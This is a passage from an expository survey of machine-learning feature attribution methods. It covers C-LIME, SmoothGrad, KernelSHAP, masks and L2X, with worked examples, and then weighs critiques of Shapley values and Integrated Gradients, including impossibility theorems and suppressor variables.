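For numerical features, adding random noise to the input is a more natural way to make copies than switching features on and off. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version of LIME, called C-LIME, that does this. It draws copies z = x + ε, where each component of ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Because the noise in each feature is independent, each coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance:

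wᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, f(z)) / σ²

By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope. So

wᵢ = E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ(z) ]

C-LIME and SmoothGrad estimate the same score. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME fits a linear model without computing any gradients.

In the running example, the noisy copy is (1 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂), and the slopes there are (1 + ε₂)² and 2(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂). Their averages are the scores:

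(1 + σ², 2)

With very little noise, the scores are the gradient, (1, 2), and x₂ matters twice as much as x₁. With σ = 1 the two features tie, and with σ = 2 the scores are (5, 2), so x₁ matters more. Each pair is the exact solution to a least-squares problem, and the problems differ only in the size of the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey reasonably include the distribution of altered copies in their checklist of what studies should report with their attributions.

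More noise also makes the scores steadier. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the scores for two inputs differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the inputs and to the length of the model's largest gradient, and inversely proportional to σ. For max(x₁, x₂), moving from the input (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) flips the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without noise, but with σ = 0.1 they change only from about (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). However, adding noise also means that the scores reflect the model's behaviour further from the input.

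### Shapley values as a regression

Shapley values also solve a regression problem. Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's on-off copies and squared error, dropped the limit on the number of coefficients, and looked for weights that would make the best fit equal the Shapley values. The result is KernelSHAP. A copy with s of the n features present gets the weight

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

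where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match f exactly at the baseline and at the input. Completeness follows at once.

The three-player game, with Shapley values of 45, 40 and 35, shows how the regression works. Each player earns 0 alone, the pairs earn 90, 80 and 70, and all three earn 120. With three players, every finite weight is 1/3, so the weights don't affect the answer. Player 1's share φ₁ should be close to 0, because that is what player 1 earns alone. The shares of players 2 and 3 should sum to about 70, the amount that pair earns. Since all the shares must sum to exactly 120, φ₁ should also be close to 50. The same reasoning for the other players turns the problem into minimising

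φ₁² + (φ₁ − 50)² + φ₂² + (φ₂ − 40)² + φ₃² + (φ₃ − 30)²

subject to φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 120. Without the constraint, the best values are the midpoints 25, 20 and 15, which sum to 60. The cheapest way to add the missing 60 is to divide it equally, which gives 45, 40 and 35.

Lundberg and Lee's proof for any number of features was incomplete. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a full one. The infinite weights fix the constant term and make the last score equal to the total minus the other scores. This leaves a weighted least-squares problem with n − 1 unknowns, whose solution is

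φ = (BᵀWB)⁻¹ BᵀWy

Each row of B describes one copy after this substitution, W contains the weights, and y contains the outputs, adjusted in the same way. The matrix to invert is usually messy, but the Shapley weights reduce it to

BᵀWB = (n − 1)/n · (I + J)

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Its inverse is n/(n − 1)·I − 1/(n − 1)·J. Multiplying everything out, the output v(S) for a set S that contains feature i gets the coefficient 1/(|S|·C(n, |S|)) in feature i's score, and the output for the same set without i gets minus that amount. These are the coefficients in Shapley's formula.

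The result adds little to the case for Shapley values, because Lundberg and Lee chose the weights to reproduce them. Someone who only wanted to imitate the model near the input would have no obvious reason to choose these weights. With ten features, a copy of the input that keeps one feature counts as much as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects among features quite differently.

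The regression is more valuable as a way to calculate the scores. It estimates them all together from a sample of subsets, and Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs of the model than estimating each score separately. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that the regression gives exact Shapley values only when it includes every subset. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) and *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) both build on the regression to design better estimators.

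Seeing the error of the fit next to the scores can also help a user tell apart models that have the same scores. The models x₁·x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both have Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2). For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the linear model matches the output on all four copies. For x₁·x₂², it predicts 1/2 when only one feature is present, but the true output is 0.

### Eight methods as one problem

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods fit the general problem, with linear models as the simple family. Some of the methods minimise the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, while the gradient-based ones minimise the squared difference between their slopes. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so the best match is the average of f's slopes over the neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply by the input because they take slopes with respect to how much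 of each feature is present.

The last column of the table gives the scores for x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, σ → 0 | slopes | (1, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes | (1 + σ², 2) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs | (1 + σ², 2) |
| Gradient times input | line from baseline, close to the input | slopes | (1, 2) |
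| Integrated Gradients | whole line from baseline to input | slopes | (1/3, 2/3) |
| LIME | on-off copies, closer ones weighted more | outputs | (1/(1 + q), 1/(1 + q)) |
| KernelSHAP | on-off copies with Shapley weights | outputs | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | copies with one feature removed | fall in output | (1, 1) |

On this account, methods disagree because they approximate the model in different places or by different measures. But fitting the framework does little to distinguish a method, because any list of scores minimises some loss, if only the squared distance from that list. Han and colleagues exclude such losses by requiring the loss to be zero only when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. This requirement also excludes relevance propagation, because its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, whereas the best approximation depends only on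 the function.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that however well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood of an input x, there is another neighbourhood of x where its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could have across all possible inputs. At the input where the explanation is most wrong, its error is at least d, because no simple model has a smaller worst-case error. The line from x to that input is the other neighbourhood.

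In the running example, the gradient gives the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is accurate near (1, 1) but predicts −2 at the baseline, where the output is 0. The Integrated Gradients scores give x₁/3 + 2x₂/3, which is correct at both the baseline and the input, but its slopes are only a third of the true slopes at the input.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, so one method could still beat another in every neighbourhood that matters. For models more complex than the simple family, the theorem does rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere. It therefore makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after specifying a neighbourhood.

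### A rule for choosing a method

Since no method can be best everywhere, Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard called model recovery, which requires a method to return f when f is itself a simple model. For a linear model with numerical features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, so they pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For numerical features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out the multiplication. They recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary features, and find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values.

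They have another reason to distrust on-off copies of numerical features. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that compares only those two inputs gives x a score of zero, even though the output rises to 1 between them.

The standard is sensible if an attribution is meant to describe the function near the input. If it is meant to measure how much each feature contributed, the standard rejects methods that give the correct answer for a linear model, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. The standard doesn't determine which purpose a user should have.

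Han and colleagues tested the methods on 100 predictions by a small network trained to predict life expectancy from national statistics. For each method, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if those features are unimportant. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best when the test's changes to the input roughly matched those in the group's own neighbourhood. The practical advice is to decide which changes to the input matter, then use the same kind of change both to choose a method and to test it.

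### Masks

Instead of giving every feature a coefficient, a method can look for a small set of features that accounts for the output. Deng and colleagues write the general problem for such methods as

S* = the set S that minimises f(x without S) + λ₁·|S| + λ₂·R(S)

The first term rewards removing features that the output depends on. The second imposes a penalty of λ₁ for each feature removed, and the third, R, penalises sets with unwanted properties, such as pixels scattered across an image. The reverse problem is to find the smallest set of features that preserves the output when all the others are removed.

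There are too many sets of features to try them all. A common approach gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends the feature with its baseline value. It then optimises all the mask values together by gradient descent on the loss. The final mask serves as the heat map.

The case for masks is that they answer a concrete question, and the user can check the answer by running the model on the masked input. But the answer may not be unique. Removing either feature from x₁·x₂² reduces the output to 0, so without the R term, and for any λ₁ between 0 and 1, removing x₁ alone is as good as removing x₂ alone, and either is better than removing both. A mask that selects one feature gives the other no credit, even though the two are interchangeable in the value function. The same happens with min(1, x₁ + x₂) when the goal is to preserve the output, because keeping either feature is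 enough.

The penalty weight λ₁ also affects the answer. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, removing both features is best if λ₁ is below 1/2, and removing neither is best if λ₁ is above 1/2. No value of λ₁ makes removing just one feature the single best choice.

### Information as the goal

Another family of methods measures how informative a set of features is. The mutual information I(X_S; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the output Y from learning the features in S, usually measured in bits. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the running example are fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, and its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Learning x₁ removes 0.31 bits. Learning x₂ as well removes the remaining 0.50 bits, which is the conditional mutual information of x₂ given x₁. A feature's information therefore depends on what is already known, just as its contribution in a game depends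 on which features have already joined.

These figures are averages over all inputs, but an attribution concerns one input. At (1, 0), for example, x₂ alone settles the output, and at (0, 1) x₁ does. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced a method called L2X that trains a network to choose a set of k features for each input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives its objective as

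maximise I(X_S; Y) over selectors e, where S = e(X) has k features

Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to predict the model's output from the selected features, with the others set to zero. More accurate predictions mean the selected features carry more information. The selector and the predictor train together, using a smooth approximation to the choice of features so that gradients can pass through it. After training, the selector explains a new input in a single pass, whereas LIME has to run the model on many altered copies of each input.

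*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes L2X as one of many methods that explain a model by removing features and observing the result. It finds that the information interpretation of L2X holds for a classifier only if the model's probabilities are the true probabilities of the labels given all the features, and the predictor's are the true probabilities given the selected features. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) reinterprets the same objective as a lower bound on a likelihood, with zeros replacing the missing features. L2X's goal is clear, but the quantity it actually maximises depends on how good its predictor is and how it fills in the missing features.

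Deng and colleagues class information-bottleneck methods with masks. These methods add noise to the features or to a layer of activations, and optimise it to keep the prediction intact while penalising each bit of information about the input that still gets through. The heat map shows where information still gets through. Because the penalty is on information instead of the number of features, a feature can be partly present.

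### Selections that encode the answer

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can encode the label in its choice of features. For example, a selector that recognises handwritten digits perfectly can reveal pixel 1 when the digit is a one, pixel 2 when it is a two, and so on. The predictor then learns to identify the digit from the pixel's position, whatever its colour. Together they classify every image correctly from a single pixel, even though that pixel may be a blank one in the corner.

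*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that the objective favours this outcome. If the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the loss penalises each selected feature, then the optimal selector reveals at most one feature per input. This result describes the optimum, which training may not reach, but *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a selector learned to encode the digit in its mask. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the same problem in text classifiers as a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain. The selector predicts a class and then picks words that lead the predictor to it, so the words are no longer the reason for the decision.

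This is a serious problem for justifying attributions by optimisation, because the cheating selector does minimise the loss. A better algorithm would only find the code more reliably. The fault is in the objective, which rewards accurate predictions from the selection without requiring them to come from the selected values.

A selector can also cheat in less obvious ways. In the coin-toss version of x₁·x₂², suppose that it may reveal one feature and always reveals a zero if there is one. When it reveals a 1, the predictor can infer that the other feature is also 1, because the selector would otherwise have revealed the zero. This is easy to miss because the selection looks like a good explanation, since a single zero settles the output. The selector commits both kinds of leakage that *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* distinguishes: label leakage, where the selection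 encodes information about the label, and feature leakage, where it encodes the values of unrevealed features.

One remedy is to train the predictor first, on randomly chosen sets of features, so that the choice of features can't encode the label, and then keep it fixed while the selector trains. In the coin-toss example, such a predictor gives the output 1 a probability of one half when its input is a single feature with value 1, which correctly shows that one feature isn't enough. The same precaution matters when researchers compare attribution methods. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that an evaluation model retrained on each method's selections can score methods highly when they encode the label in the positions of the missing features.

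*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* suggests having the selector only summarise the text, without any exposure to the task. The selector then has no decision to encode, but it cannot choose words by how much they matter to the decision. A third option, used by Watson and colleagues, is to search for a set of features separately for each input instead of learning a selector. This takes longer, but it removes the second network that could learn to encode the decision in its selection.

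Fixing the predictor prevents it from reading a code, but the selection can still depend on hidden features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* reports finding no existing method that guarantees selections free of information about hidden features. A selector can guarantee this by revealing features one at a time and basing each choice, including whether to stop, only on the values already revealed. In the coin-toss example, it could always reveal x₁ first, stop if it is 0, and otherwise reveal x₂. At (1, 0) it must then reveal both features, although x₂ alone would have determined the output.

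## The sceptical view: no justification without a stated task

Sceptics hold that an attribution method has no justification until someone states the question its scores are meant to answer and shows that they help to answer it. People read scores to find something out, such as whether paying off a debt would lower an estimated risk. Completeness, a Taylor expansion or a least-squares fit gives the scores a definite mathematical property, but sceptics argue that no general-purpose rationale of this kind shows that the scores help with such a question. They see a similar gap in a selector that minimises its loss by encoding the answer in its choice of pixels but gives its user nothing to act on.

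Bilodeau and colleagues formalise this view in a theorem about methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They worry about how people use such methods. For example, they cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

### Scores as evidence in a test

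Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses about the model, using only the attribution scores for one input. In the task they call recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In spurious feature identification, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to small changes in a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. Both tasks concern how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance δ of its current value while the others stay fixed.

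Specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is measured for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and any other way of guessing also gives a total of 1. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every way of using its scores,

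specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that part of the baseline lies outside the range of feature values the user is asking about, which is usually true of a black image or a vector of zeros. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of modest size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores do identify the model's behaviour.

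### Any score with any local behaviour

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness and linearity then require that feature's score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline, so the score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, however far that is from the input being explained.

Suppose the feature x has value 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range, one model's output rises as x and another's falls as 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line from its value at 0.9 to an output of 6 at the baseline. The feature's score is then 1 − 6 = −5 in both models, so no rule based only on the score can distinguish the rising model from the falling one. Changing the output at the baseline could produce any other score without affecting either model's behaviour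 near the input.

The score of −5 is a correct answer to "Why 1 rather than 6?". The theorem shows that this is a different question from "What would happen if I raised this feature slightly?". A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

The plain gradient does distinguish the two models, because their slopes at the input are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient can separate features that barely affect the output from features that clearly affect it, with perfect specificity and sensitivity. How small the changes must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply a short distance away.

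A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead, so they also study models of the form

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input 1, they find that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, let n be 2 and let the baseline be a distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

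The bound depends on the baseline more than the stated condition reflects. A baseline fixed at 0.8 meets that condition, but the signs then differ only about 2% of the time, because the baseline is so close to the input that the total change nearly follows the slope. The 25% figure requires a further condition, such as a baseline that averages zero.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real models, using five tabular datasets (on wines, credit approvals, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 inputs. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. For recourse,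 they compared the average output above the feature's original value with the average below it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients, but neither baseline tested was reliable. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

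The results on tabular data are good evidence that the theorem applies to more than contrived models. Both tasks favour methods that look only near the input, and Han and colleagues had already found that methods do best when a test's changes resemble their own. But users ask these local questions, so this mismatch is also a reason not to use SHAP to answer them. The image results are weaker evidence, because each test covered ten individual pixels chosen at random, and few people want to know the effect of one pixel. The SHAP software also estimated those pixels' scores by blocking out groups of pixels.

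### How much the user has to know about the model

The usual reply to the theorem is that trained models aren't arbitrary functions, so the worst case needn't occur in practice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out what this reply requires. They start from the class of functions that the model could be, given what the user knows. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was still possible given only the prediction being explained.

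Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because bending the function in a tiny region around the input can give it any slope there without changing its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, since the slope at one point then constrains the function nearby. A limit on steepness alone is not enough. Shapley values are informative for decision trees with a known depth limit, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

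One of their cases is a problem for defenders of SHAP. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's SHAP score is exactly its function's output minus that function's average, which is an ideal score. Yet if those functions are trees of unlimited depth, the scores provide no information about the model's predictions for any finite random sample of other inputs. Adding explanations for any finite number of further inputs doesn't change this.

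The reply therefore works for users who know a suitable limit on the model's complexity, but people who receive an explanation of a loan decision rarely know one. Even for users who do, informativeness is a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it by restricting the model's behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood, whether or not anyone cares about that neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient". Their results cover tabular data. They also accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploration, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

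### Asking the model directly

Someone with a precise question and access to the model can simply run it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for spurious features if the output can't change faster than a known rate. The test runs the model on random values of the feature from the range of interest and counts the model as sensitive if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. It never gives a false positive. It can miss a real effect, but the limit on the rate of change prevents a large effect from being confined to a tiny part of the range, so the chance of missing it shrinks with every run. The impossibility theorem still applies to complete and linear methods under the same limit.

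The test needs a modest number of model runs for one feature, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether changes of 5% in the features can alter the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. A small network can process 20,000 inputs quickly, but testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is infeasible. The result also applies only to the question the user specified. Bilodeau and colleagues present the method as a starting point, because methods that need less computation exist but lack comparable guarantees.

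### Rankings that change with the random seed

Many users want a ranking of features for a whole model instead of scores for one input. They often get it by averaging the absolute SHAP scores over many inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such a ranking can't have three desirable properties at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another:

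- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio in one trained model, but lower in another trained on the same data from a different random seed. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model too, but a faithful ranking of that model must put the debt-to-income ratio first.

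Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as part of a collection of 305 theorems. The central result assumes only the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, the first gets a higher score in some trained models and the second gets a higher score in others. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped, so both orders occur.

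Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. Income and the debt ratio are correlated, but one may be more useful than the other. Correlation alone therefore doesn't guarantee the Rashomon property, and checking for it requires retraining the model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. On a well-known breast cancer dataset, they report that models ranked a pair of features in different orders 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

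The predictions of how lopsided the scores become are less secure than the impossibility theorem. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, they rely on the assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. With a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the dominant feature will have 5.26 times as many splits as the others in its group. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. The theorem doesn't use this formula, so these errors don't affect it.

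Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This gives up completeness and describes what models of this kind tend to rely on. A lender explaining a decision needs to know what the deployed model relies on, so it doesn't matter that a retrained model would rank the features differently. The theorem is a problem for someone who wants one ranking to describe both the deployed model and models of its kind.

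### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that an instrument records a signal z, which is either 1 or −1, but adds some noise η. A second sensor records the noise by itself:

x₁ = z + η  
x₂ = η

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. If z is 1 and η is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion all give scores of (4, −3). The plain gradient is (1, −1). All of these methods give x₂ a substantial score, although x₂ alone carries no information about z because the noise is independent of the signal.

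Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores for a more general case, where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear model still gives x₂ a non-zero weight, which can be larger than that of x₁. Suppressors can also arise in ordinary data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may use age to identify unusual blood pressure.

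Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, the real quantity the model predicts. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most of what people want from attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may wrongly reject a good model. A scientist may mistake the feature for a new risk factor. A patient may try to change it, which could alter the prediction but not the disease.

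Tests that remove features and measure how much the predictions worsen don't expose the problem. Removing x₂ changes the model's output to z + η and makes its predictions worse, so these tests confirm that x₂ is important.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

One reply is that attributions should explain the model, and the model does use x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target. Under the first meaning, −3 is the right score. If the second sensor broke and always recorded 0, the model's output would rise from 1 to 4. An engineer would want to know about that dependence, and a score of zero for x₂ would hide it.

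This reply rebuts the charge that the scores are wrong, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from them. Haufe and colleagues point out that knowing a model uses a feature doesn't reveal why. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another feature so that its output doesn't depend on sex. An auditor needs to tell these cases apart but can't do so from the scores alone.

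Methods that satisfy the association property can instead violate the null-feature axiom. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, as Haufe and colleagues want. But if the data also contained a third feature equal to z that the model ignored, Pattern would give it a score of 1, while the axiom requires 0.

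The association property is also too strict for some interactions. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so both would have to score zero, even though a model given both coins would predict the target perfectly.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors have criticised SHAP since 2023 using formal logic. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Watson and colleagues also search for sufficient sets, but they accept a high probability of the prediction instead of a guarantee.

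Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Keeping x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. To compute the Shapley values, let absent features be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 once x₁ is known, 5/4 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known. The scores are

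φ₁ = ½·(1 − 3/4) + ½·(1 − 5/4) = 0  
φ₂ = ½·(5/4 − 3/4) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4

The only relevant feature scores zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Earlier papers contain many such cases. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so the problem isn't confined to models with sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP.

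That conclusion goes further than the examples support. In the table above, x₁ scores zero because learning its value raises the expected output by 1/4 in one order and lowers it by 1/4 in the other. Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and they do so correctly here. The example refutes the common belief that a feature with a score of zero doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues refute it in another way. But the example doesn't show how often contributions cancel exactly in trained models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains that its examples come from choosing the outputs at a tree's leaves so that the influential features score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions have these problems to future research.

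Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives scores of (1, 0). They prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for models that output categories instead of numbers.

The drawback is that the new scores don't reflect how much the output changes. For 9x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with both features either 0 or 1, both must be fixed to guarantee an output of exactly 10, so each scores 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues allow for a tolerance when outputs are numbers. With a tolerance of 2, fixing x₁ alone is enough, and the scores become (1, 0). Neither result shows that x₁ counts nine times as much as x₂. The new scores also fail to distinguish x₁·x₂², (x₁ + x₂)/2 and min(1, x₁ + x₂) when the features are 0 or 1, because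 all three get (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1).

Checking a guarantee over every possible input is too hard for complex models, so nuSHAP, the software for the new scores, checks it only on a sample, such as the training data. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was about 0 for the digits but 0.84 for a dataset on iris flowers, so their summary that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap also shows only that the two scores measure different things. Which one to use depends on whether the user wants to know what guarantees a prediction or what moves it away from the average.

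### What stating a task would involve

Haufe and colleagues regard the usual axioms as sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation. For example, the null-feature axiom fixes the score of a feature the model ignores, but not what the other scores should mean. They also object that LIME's creators never said which features it should highlight, so its algorithm in effect defines the importance it measures. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data where the right answer is known.

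Different users would then need different methods. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model treats people unfairly because of their race. A doctor may want to know whether a feature has a biological connection to a disease, and a developer may want to find features that the model doesn't need. The first two questions depend on how the data arose as well as on the model. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* adds that anyone who proposes a method should describe how they expect people to use the explanation, and show that people who use it this way do better at the task.

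Most research doesn't meet these demands. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that 77% of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it.

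Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that foundations can come later, as in deep learning, where methods succeeded long before any theory explained why. They answer that deep learning could clearly measure progress by the accuracy of its predictions, and explainability has no equivalent measure. That is a good reason to define tasks. Even so, about 76% of respondents to their survey said that current methods had helped them moderately or significantly, although 44% said that they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

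The demand for a stated task is hardest to meet when users don't yet know what to ask. Few people would have thought to test whether Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier depended on the word "Posting". LIME's scores prompted the question, and the researchers answered it by counting words in the training data. Scores used this way need only lead people to real faults often enough to be worth the time spent checking, even if they don't measure importance exactly. Researchers could state and test that requirement too.

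## Do the axioms single out one method?

Defenders of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients treat the usual axioms as more than sanity checks because they claim that only one method satisfies them. The claim rests on published proofs, several of which were wrong.

### The axiom that Lundberg and Lee dropped

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They relied on a theorem by Young that also requires symmetry. They dropped that condition because they believed consistency implies it, but a counterexample by van Batenburg shows that it doesn't.

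The counterexample is a method that removes the features in one fixed order and scores each one by how much the output falls when it is removed. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two features present, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. Removing the first feature lowers the output from 3 to 1, so it scores 2. Removing the second then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it scores 1. The scores sum to 3, and a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds more in every combination. The method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but it gives different scores to two interchangeable features.

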